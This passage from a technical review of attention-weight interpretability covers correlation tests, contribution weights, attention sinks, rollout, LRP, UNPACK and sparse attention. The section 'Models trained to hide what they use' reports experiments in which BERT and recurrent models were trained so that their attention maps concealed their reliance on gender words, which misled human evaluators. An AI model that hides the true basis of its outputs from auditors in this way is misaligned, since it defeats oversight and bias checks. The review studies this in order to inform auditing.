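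Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, take the objection about overwritten weights further. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which we show that one thing causes another by changing only the first and holding the other relevant factors fixed. Woodward calls this a surgical intervention. Attention weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute, so Grimsley and colleagues conclude that nobody can intervene surgically on the weights and that the weights therefore cannot give causal explanations. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead.

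That conclusion looks too strong. The shuffling test overwrote the weights and left every state as it was, but the model itself always computes the same weights from the same states. The test therefore shows how much the output depends on the weights, given these states, but not what the model would have answered if it had processed the text differently and attended to another word as a result.

### Models trained to hide what they use

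An auditor who examines someone else's model has a more practical worry: the developer may have trained it to display harmless weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this deliberately. They chose words that the model should not appear to use, such as "she" or "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the chosen words)

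The penalty is zero when those words get no weight and rises steeply as their total approaches 1. The number λ sets how much it counts against accuracy. One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. Another was to identify a person's gender, which the researchers had labelled from the pronouns alone. With λ at 0.1, the results were:

| Model and task | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: weight on gender words | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: weight on gender words |
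|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Recurrent, gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |

For BERT, the weight is the largest that any head assigned from the position that feeds the classifier. The models must still have used gender words, because they stayed more accurate than models given text without those words. But on a sentiment task where the method discouraged attention to nearly half of each text, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, although BERT's stayed at about 91%.

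Pruthi and colleagues found that the models got around the penalty in two ways. The recurrent network moved the information to neighbouring states before the attention step. When the researchers set the remaining weights on pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler model applied attention directly to the embeddings, so it couldn't move the information. Instead, it learned much larger embeddings for the gender words, so that a tiny weight was enough. Its accuracy dropped to about 50% when the researchers removed that weight.

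The method also worked on tasks where the correct alignment is known. When a model writes a sequence of words in reverse, each output word comes from exactly one input position. An ordinary model put 94.1% of its attention weight on that position. A manipulated one put 0.01% there and still got 99.8% of the words right. In some manipulated models, the weight was one or two positions away from the correct one.

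Three graduate students then looked at heat maps for 50 biographies from each kind of occupation model. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions, but none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4. An adversary of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained also hid the influence of gender completely, but it scored only 1.00 for trust because it usually put all its weight on one uninformative word.

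Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these experiments don't show that attention weights conceal anything in ordinary models. Given these results, though, an auditor can't use attention weights to rule out bias without also knowing how the developer trained the model.

### What the dispute settled

By 2023 the two sides agreed on much. Jain and Wiegreffe noted that both searches had found alternative weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They held that attention in recurrent networks can be faithful under certain conditions, but were less hopeful that it could explain individual predictions of current models. There is still no general proof either way, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes both positions as based mainly on experiments.

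The correlation test now looks weaker than the others. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) measured how well attention and five newer importance methods agreed with one another. In a recurrent model on IMDb, the newer methods agreed fairly well among themselves, with tau between 0.56 and 0.94, while attention reached at most 0.25 with any of them. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the agreement among the newer methods mostly disappeared, with tau between 0.07 and 0.14 except for two pairs of methods that work in mostly the same way. Attention, combined across layers, had a tau between 0.13 and 0.25 with the newer methods, slightly higher than most of them had with each other.

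If the measures disagree this much, we can learn little about attention from its low correlation with one of them. Neely and colleagues add that two heat maps can highlight mostly the same words and still have a tau near zero, because the unimportant words are ranked differently. They also doubt that each prediction has a single ideal ranking. Their objection applies mainly to using the same test on transformers. It weakens the 2019 results less, since those came from recurrent models, where gradients and leave-one-out did agree.

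Even a perfect correlation could mislead, because the usual tests compare the size of an input's effect but not its direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out this problem in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They tested models that answer questions about images, and in many cases removing the inputs with the highest weights made the model more confident in its answer. In those cases, the inputs had counted against the answer that the weights were supposed to explain.

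Neely and colleagues suggest that practitioners try several methods and have people check which explanations match their intuition in each case. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, but intuition can be misled, as it was for the students who saw no sign of gender bias in the manipulated heat maps.

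## Can the weights be corrected for what is carried and traced back to the words?

A heat map of raw attention weights doesn't show how much information a head takes from each position or which words that information came from. To correct for this, some researchers replace each weight with a measure of what the head moved, and others trace influence back through the layers to the input tokens.

### Counting what a head moves

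A head adds this weighted sum to the residual stream, where α is an attention weight and v is the value after the output matrix has transformed it:

head output = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

A heat map shows only the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of αv, the value vector multiplied by its weight. They tested this norm weighting on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found very large weights on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark where a passage begins and ends. Norm weighting showed that BERT takes little from these positions, because their value vectors tend to be short when their weights are large. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and value-vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

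BERT also reduces the contribution of common words, which a heat map of attention weights can't show. The rarer a word was in the training data, the longer its value vectors tended to be (rank correlation 0.75), but the weights hardly varied with frequency (0.06).

To check the measure against known answers, Kobayashi and colleagues tested it on word alignment, the task that first made attention maps popular. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and linked each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with norm weighting. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Norm weighting helped, but the choice of layer mattered far more, since the average error rate across all layers was 68.5% with raw weights and 60.4% with norm weighting.

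Length says nothing about direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account by measuring how far each term reaches in the direction of the output o:

contribution of position j = αⱼ × (length of vⱼ / length of o) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The contributions sum to 1 because the terms add up to the output. Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative.

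Suppose that a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token, whose value is small, and 0.2 on a later word with a larger value. With single numbers as values, the contributions are:

| Case | Position | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 17% |
| | Word | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 83% |
| Opposite directions | First token | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −25% |
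| | Word | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 125% |

A heat map would shade the first token darkest in both cases, although the word supplies most of the output. Norm weighting would give the first token 17% and the word 83% both times, because it leaves out the minus sign. The contribution weights show that in the second case the first token reduced the output from 0.40 to 0.32.

The first case is close to what happens in real models. In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but contributed only 14.2% of the output. For all other tokens, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions. Multiplying it by the relative length of the value raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. So for tokens other than the first, raw weights are a rough guide to contributions, mostly because they leave out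 direction.

### Removing the tokens that rank highest

Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token by its average contribution to later positions, set the values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. They also ran the same test on the lowest-scoring tokens. If the measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

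On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention and two versions of norm weighting in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst. Adding direction to the measure helped more than adding length. The ranking was much the same on educational web text, except for an irregular curve when the researchers removed DeepSeek-7B's highest-scoring tokens. LLaMA-3.1-8B also stayed accurate on several question-answering benchmarks through more removals when the researchers used contribution weights to choose what to remove.

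The test somewhat favours contribution weights. They are largest for the vectors that make up most of an attention block's output, so it is not surprising that deleting those vectors disturbs the model most. The test also removes values at a position rather than words from the text, so it doesn't show which words mattered.

The main results also leave out the tokens that receive the most attention. Cunningham and Cirone protected from deletion every token whose state pointed in almost the same direction as the state of the special token at the start of the text (a cosine above 0.95). They argue that these tokens carry no meaning and that deleting them would confuse the comparison. When they allowed these tokens to be deleted, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights did gradual damage.

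They count this against raw attention, which seems right if importance means carrying content. But a token can contribute little to a head's output and still be essential to the model. The test treats a larger rise in error as better, and by that standard raw attention had found the tokens whose removal hurt the models most. Qwen3-8B has several such tokens, and most of the measures ranked them as unimportant, so the model also got worse early when the researchers removed low-scoring tokens.

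### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a great deal of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies of sinks, reports that the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models.

The usual explanation is that the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, even when no position holds anything the head could use. The head can then avoid adding noise by putting its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. BERT's separator tokens fit this explanation, since they receive large weights and have short value vectors.

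The word at the first position can be almost irrelevant to how much attention that position receives. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the sink arises in the smallest GPT-2 model. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark its position, and the first feedforward network turns the vector for position 1 into a few very large numbers. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant to every query, and the key matrices convert the large numbers into a close match with that constant. Every query therefore matches the first position, whatever the text.

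They confirmed this by changing one part at a time and measuring the average weight that later tokens put on the first position:

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Embedding of the first token set to zero | 0.561 |
| Constant removed from the queries | 0.251 |
| Position vector 1 replaced by position vector 2 | 0.017 |

Erasing the word did not affect the sink, but changing the position vector almost removed it. In GPT-2, the shading on a sentence's first word in a heat map mostly reflects the word's position. Other models lack one or another of these parts and still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

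Researchers disagree about what sinks do. Some think a sink is just a safe place to put unused attention, which also slows the mixing of states, as in the Gemma 7B experiment described earlier. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the values of ordinary tokens point slightly in a common direction, with a cosine of about 0.2 between them, while the sink's value points slightly away from them, with a cosine of about −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the many small weights on irrelevant words add up to an unwanted push in the common direction, which the sink cancels.

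The example with opposite directions shows how cancelling differs from storing. If the sink's value is −0.1 and the word's is 2, the head's output is zero when the sink has a weight of about 0.95, but −0.1 when it has a weight of 1. If the sink were purely passive, more weight on it would always reduce the output. Cunningham and Cirone found the smallest outputs at sink weights well below 1, as expected from cancelling.

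They also shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. This is good evidence that sinks contribute something. It is weaker evidence that their purpose is suppression, because a model might rely on a vector that appears in every text, whatever its direction.

Both accounts may be right about different heads. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Some sinks had values less than a fifth as long as normal. Setting those values to zero changed little, but replacing them with ordinary values was disruptive, as we would expect if the heads were using these sinks to add nothing. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length and sent nearly the same vector to every position. Removing their contribution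 changed the model's final states. Both kinds appear as a dark column on an attention map, so we need the values to tell whether a head is adding almost nothing or sending the same information to every position.

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 reduce sinks. The best known is gated attention, which adds an input-dependent gate that can scale down a head's output. When a head's output isn't useful, the gate can close, so its attention weight no longer has to go to a sink. Su and colleagues also describe changes to the softmax and learned attention biases.

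These designs alone don't make attention maps readable. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to vision transformers, the sinks that do nothing disappeared, but there were more sinks that broadcast information. Registers, which are extra tokens added to give the model working space, became sinks themselves. A gate also adds a number that the heat map leaves out, and a weight of 0.9 means little in a head whose gate is nearly closed.

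### Attention rollout and attention flow

Even a perfect measure of what a head moved would trace it only to the state it came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. One of them, attention rollout, treats the weights as proportions, as the "not good" example did. It multiplies the weights along each route from a state back to an input token, then adds the products.

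For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights over the heads and then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

A = 0.5 × average attention weights + 0.5 × I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Take a left-to-right model with two layers and two tokens. In both layers, the second position puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on itself. Averaging (0.8, 0.2) with (0, 1) for the residual connection gives (0.4, 0.6). The first position can draw only on itself, so its row is (1, 0). Two layers up, the second position holds:

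0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.36)

The result is 64% for the first token and 36% for the second, while the last layer's raw weights alone would suggest 80% and 20%. Much depends on the assumption that attention supplies half of each new state:

| Calculation | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the last layer only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both layers, without the residual connection | 0.96 | 0.04 |
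| Rollout, with attention supplying half of each state | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| The same, with attention supplying a fifth | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Using a fifth instead of half puts the second token ahead. A fifth is probably more accurate for BERT, given the 18.8% reported earlier for a whole attention block.

Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and uses a standard maximum-flow algorithm to calculate the most that could flow from each input token to a given state. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow takes the smallest weight along a route, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. In the example, the direct route from the second token has a capacity of 0.6. The first token has two routes that each carry 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The two results don't sum to 1 because the algorithm computes each one separately. Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. Doubling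 the length of a text multiplies the work by about four for rollout and about sixteen for flow.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that read the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, ranked the words by how much this changed the correct answer's probability, and compared that ranking with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

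Despite the apparently large improvement, rollout mostly recovered in the last layer what raw weights already showed in the first, where no mixing has happened yet and their correlation was 0.69. With a pretrained DistilBERT model on film reviews, neither rollout nor flow helped much. The correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods use only the attention weights and ignore the values and the feedforward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, a 2026 paper on rollout's mathematical properties, states that its results describe propagation under the rollout approximation, not exactly how the states change. Rollout also gives a text the same map no matter which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it can't separate the words that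 favour "positive" from those that favour "negative".

In left-to-right models, every later position can see the early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour those tokens unless users corrected for this. In the two-token example, the second token's share is multiplied by 0.6 at each layer, so after 12 layers rollout would give it 0.2%. Attention sinks at the first token add to this bias. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text, rollout found the relevant passages much less precisely than AtMan's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output.

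### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers developed for image classifiers in 2015, instead works backwards from the output. It divides the score of one output, such as "negative", among the numbers in the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the input. The shares, called relevance, should add up to the original score at every layer.

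Credit is easy to divide in a linear layer. If an output of 10 is the sum of 6 from one input and 4 from another, the inputs receive credit of 6 and 4. But attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so the method needs a rule for dividing credit between them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early example, avoided part of this problem. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to rank heads in a translation model but did not trace credit all the way back to the input words.

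In 2021, Chefer and colleagues combined LRP with rollout. Their method uses relevance and gradients to reweight the attention in each layer, then rolls out the result over the layers, as described in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024). Unlike plain rollout, it gives a separate map for each possible output. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) shows an image with two dogs in which this method highlights the dog that matches the predicted class, while rollout highlights both. This is an advantage, but a map that highlights the correct dog is mainly evidence of plausibility.

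Later versions of LRP differ in how they treat the attention weights. CP-LRP holds them fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax and divides it equally between the queries and keys.

An equal split sounds fair, but the result can depend on the order of the calculation. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

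| Calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of setting each number to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Moving the brackets changes the explanation, even though the function and the answer stay the same. The researchers also built two networks that computed exactly the same function but did the operations in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

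They then compared the methods on BERT models trained to classify film reviews. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the effect of deleting one token at a time. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with deletion | SST: gap | IMDb: correlation with deletion | IMDb: gap |
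|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Both versions of LRP clearly beat rollout. On SST, CP-LRP, which ignores how the attention weights arose, agreed better with the results of deleting tokens than AttnLRP did, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute the difference to the softmax step. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the current scores, which can be very inaccurate when a whole token is removed.

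The IMDb results also raise a doubt about using single-token deletion as the reference for the correlations. When tokens were removed cumulatively, both versions of LRP had about twice the gap of single-token deletion. Long reviews are redundant, so deleting any one word may change little even if the words matter a great deal together. A low correlation with deletion therefore doesn't by itself show that a method is wrong.

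No rule avoids this kind of problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type rests on assumptions, and they recommend that studies report which rule they used to pass relevance backwards. Relevance also doesn't automatically add up correctly. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that LRP can break down on newer vision transformers in ways the usual evaluation scores don't show.

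### UNPACK

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published UNPACK, which derives most of its rules from the structure of the transformer. It relies on two facts: the residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, and attention heads and feedforward networks both select vectors from a set and add them up. A head uses attention weights to select values, and a feedforward network uses the activity of its neurons to select vectors stored in its parameters.

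UNPACK runs the model once, holds every selection at the level it had in that run, and works backwards from the score of a chosen next token:

1. It gives each component credit for the amount it added to that score.
2. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head drew on, according to how far each weighted value reaches in the relevant direction.
3. It divides each position's credit equally between the query, the key and the value, and passes each third to the earlier components that wrote them.
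4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until all the credit has reached the input embeddings. Feedforward networks get a similar treatment, with neurons in place of positions.

Deeper in the model, step 2 uses nearly the same calculation as contribution weights, so UNPACK both measures what heads move and traces it back to the words. When some contributions are negative, shares such as −25% and 125% can grow uncontrollably over many layers. UNPACK limits this by keeping the divisor at or above 80% of the terms' total size, ignoring signs. In the earlier example, the terms −0.08 and 0.40 have a total size of 0.48, so the divisor is 0.384 instead of 0.32. The shares become −21% and 104%, which no longer sum to 100%, so the total credit is only approximately preserved.

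Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK in three ways. First, they removed the connections between components in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each layer, UNPACK's scores for the strength of a component's connections had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage caused by removing them.

They then tested it on a mechanism that other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 Small. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model predicts "Alice", the name that occurs only once. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from the name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. For the three known connections they checked, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases and usually ranked it among the top three.

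Finally, they erased input tokens cumulatively in 300 sentences and measured the gap between the curves, this time in the probability of the predicted token:

| Method | Gap | Sentences with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information flow routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

Here AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP, so the better way to treat attention weights seems to depend on the model and the test. Information flow routes, a 2024 method that traces the sizes of vectors through the residual stream, almost matched UNPACK even though its scores don't depend on which token the model predicted. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding words that matter for almost any prediction, without explaining why the model chose one token over another.

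UNPACK measures contribution, which can differ from causal effect. It attributed large contributions to first-layer components whether or not the prompt repeated a name, while components in the known mechanism contributed much less without the repetition. Chen and colleagues could distinguish the two groups only because they had matching prompts without the repetition, and they note that not every task offers such prompts.

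### What the corrections take as given

All these methods accept some part of the computation as it was in the original run. They differ most in how they treat the attention weights:

| Method | Treatment of the attention weights | Reaches the input tokens | Depends on the chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm weighting, contribution weights | Fixed | No | No |
| Rollout, flow | Fixed | Yes | No |
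| Chefer and colleagues | Reweighted by relevance and gradients | Yes | Yes |
| CP-LRP | Fixed | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Half the credit goes back through them to queries and keys | Yes | Yes |
| UNPACK | Fixed, but queries and keys get two thirds of the credit | Yes | Yes |

Other parts are held fixed too. For example, UNPACK treats the scaling in layer normalisation as a constant, although it depends on the whole state.

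The example with Alice and Bob shows why holding the attention weights fixed matters. The second "Bob" decides the answer, since "Alice gave a drink to" would call for "Bob" instead. But the heads that produce the answer copy it from the position of "Alice", and in a left-to-right model the state there contains nothing about later words. If we hold the attention weights fixed, "Alice" gets all the credit for what these heads copy from that position, and the second "Bob" gets none, although it is the reason the heads attended to "Alice".

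UNPACK does better here because it also follows the queries. In every case tested, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name were among the sources it found for the copying heads' queries, and they typically ranked first. However, it relies on a fixed split between queries, keys and values that its designers chose. A share of credit also doesn't show what a query matched in the key at "Alice". Finding that out would require breaking the attention score down into learned features.

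## Can a model be trained so that its attention is readable?

The corrections described so far adjust a model's heat maps, but other researchers have changed the model itself. Some train each state to stay close to the word at its position, so that a weight on the state is also a weight on the word. Others train heads to attend to very few positions, hoping the remaining weights will be easier to read.

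### Pushing states apart

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, suspected that shuffling the attention weights of recurrent classifiers changed their predictions so little because the hidden states in a text were nearly the same. They measured this similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each state and the text's mean state. Conicity is 1 when all the states point in the same direction. In ordinary recurrent models it was between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the task, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

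Suppose a text has only two states, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is almost the same vector. If the states are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the sum from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the states more different. One subtracts from each new state the part that points in the average direction of the states before it. The other, the Diversity LSTM, adds conicity to the training loss, so that training reduces the similarity of the states along with the prediction error. This table compares an ordinary recurrent model with the Diversity LSTM. The last column is the correlation between the attention weights and the gradients of the input words:

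| Task | Accuracy | Conicity | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 89.5% → 88.5% | 0.69 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 95.6% → 95.4% | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Paraphrases (Quora) | 78.7% → 78.4% | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 78.2% → 77.0% | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1% → 58.2% | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

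On Yelp, where punctuation made up only 11% of the tokens, the ordinary model put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation and the Diversity LSTM put 3.1%. In the Diversity LSTM, shuffling the weights now changed the output considerably, and on several tasks deleting far fewer highly weighted states flipped the decision. Graduate students who compared heat maps from the two models preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72% of the Yelp examples and 62% of the SNLI examples.

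The shuffling result follows almost directly from the training goal, because different weightings of dissimilar states give different sums. The agreement with gradients is better evidence, because those gradients are taken with respect to the input words. But low conicity only means that the states differ from one another. If each state encoded only the word to its left, conicity would be just as low, but every heat map would be off by one position, as happened in some of the models Pruthi and colleagues manipulated.

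### Making each state keep its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tied states to words more directly. They argue that a classifier has no incentive to keep the word at each position, because training rewards only the right label. One of their remedies, tying, penalises the distance between each state h and the embedding e of its own word, averaged over the T tokens of the text:

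penalty = (δ / T) × (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖h_T − e_T‖²)

The number δ sets how strong the penalty is. Another remedy is to also train the network to fill in randomly hidden words from the states at their positions, as in BERT's training. For comparison, Tutek and Šnajder also tried appending each word's embedding to its state.

They then replaced the learned attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. On film reviews from IMDb, with the kind of attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the F1 scores (out of 100) were:

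| Model | F1 with learned weights | Drop with equal weights | Drop with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Embedding appended to the state | 88.3 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| Filling in hidden words | 87.5 | 22.8 | 26.5 |

Tying made the model depend heavily on its attention weights and lowered its score by about one point. Training the model to fill in hidden words was less reliable. With dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, it made the IMDb model slightly less sensitive to the weights than the ordinary model.

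Tutek and Šnajder also tested a close variant of the appended embedding, which adds the embedding to the state instead. On the measure they used, this roughly doubled the information that IMDb states shared with their own words, from 2.5 to 5.0, while tying reached 5.2. Yet they report that the variant was about as insensitive to the attention weights as the model with appended embeddings. Keeping the word in the state is evidently not enough if the state can also hold information from the rest of the text. Transformers are in a similar position, since their residual connections carry the word forward but don't keep out information from other words.

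Tutek and Šnajder also looked at what each state would predict on its own. In the ordinary model, almost all the states in a review often gave nearly the same prediction as the model made for the whole review, even at neutral words. Tying moved the predictions at neutral words towards a probability of 0.5 and left only a few states with a clear prediction, so it mattered which states the model attended to.

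If the tying penalty is too strong, each state becomes its word's embedding and the network stops using context. Losing context lowers accuracy only slightly on film reviews, where Mohankumar and colleagues got 88.3% from a model with no context at all. On a simple question-answering task, the same model got 42%, while the ordinary recurrent model got 99%. Tutek and Šnajder tested only two-way classification.

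Depth may be another problem. In preliminary tests on IMDb, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the tied model's score by 56 points with one recurrent layer, 51 with two and only 8 with three. The model that filled in hidden words didn't follow this pattern, and Tutek and Šnajder call the results far from conclusive. They also say their methods are not foolproof, and testing them properly would require texts in which people have marked the relevant words.

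### Sparse weights in a single attention layer

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, is an alternative to the softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. It finds the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. It does this by subtracting the same threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the resulting weights sum to 1.

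Meister and colleagues also used sparsegen, a version with an adjustable parameter λ. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax. Here are the results for "The film dragged", with scores half as large as in the first example of an attention head:

| | The | film | dragged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Softmax | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
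| Sparsemax (λ = 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For sparsemax, the threshold is 0.25. A larger λ spreads the scores further apart and produces more zeros.

Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention weights are a very good guide to which states matter. On IMDb, switching from softmax to sparsemax raised the rank correlation between the weights and the gradients of the states from 0.77 to 0.98 in the recurrent model, and from 0.76 to 0.92 in the transformer. Much of this agreement is automatic, because a state with zero weight can't affect the output through the attention layer.

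The correlation with the input words fell instead, from 0.36 to 0.31 in the recurrent model and from 0.67 to 0.44 in the transformer. On IMDb, it also tended to fall as Meister and colleagues increased λ. The trend is less clear across all three datasets. Agreement with the words fell in seven of twelve comparisons and rose in five, counting both gradients and deletion.

They also tested whether sparse attention leaves only a few influential words, and found that importance stayed widely spread over the input at every setting. But the paper contradicts itself about whether sparser attention spreads importance out or concentrates it. It concludes that importance spreads out, yet it reports negative correlations between λ and the entropy of word importance in all six comparisons, from −0.41 to −0.94. By the paper's formula, a larger λ means sparser attention, so the negative correlations mean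 that entropy fell and importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser. Either the signs in the table, the λ values in the experiment or the conclusion must be wrong, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may push information into other states, but their measurements offer little support for this. With sparsemax, the entropy of the words' influence on each state fell slightly in five of six cases and rose by 0.01 in the other. It is safer to conclude that sparse attention left the mixing roughly unchanged and so didn't solve the problem.

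In contrast, *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) found that sparse attention explained a model's decisions better by the paper's own measure. The answer may therefore depend on how explanations are judged.

### Sparse attention in every layer

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse throughout existing language models. They gave every possible connection between two positions in a head a gate that is either open or closed. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets the chance that the gate is open:

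P(gate open) = 1 / (1 + e^(−qᵢ·kⱼ))

The head computes its softmax weights as usual, then multiplies each one by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is closed. The resulting weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can attend to no tokens.

Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to the prediction loss staying at or below a target. The training procedure gradually shifts emphasis towards closing gates when the loss is below the target, and back towards accuracy when it is above. Draye and colleagues set the targets slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

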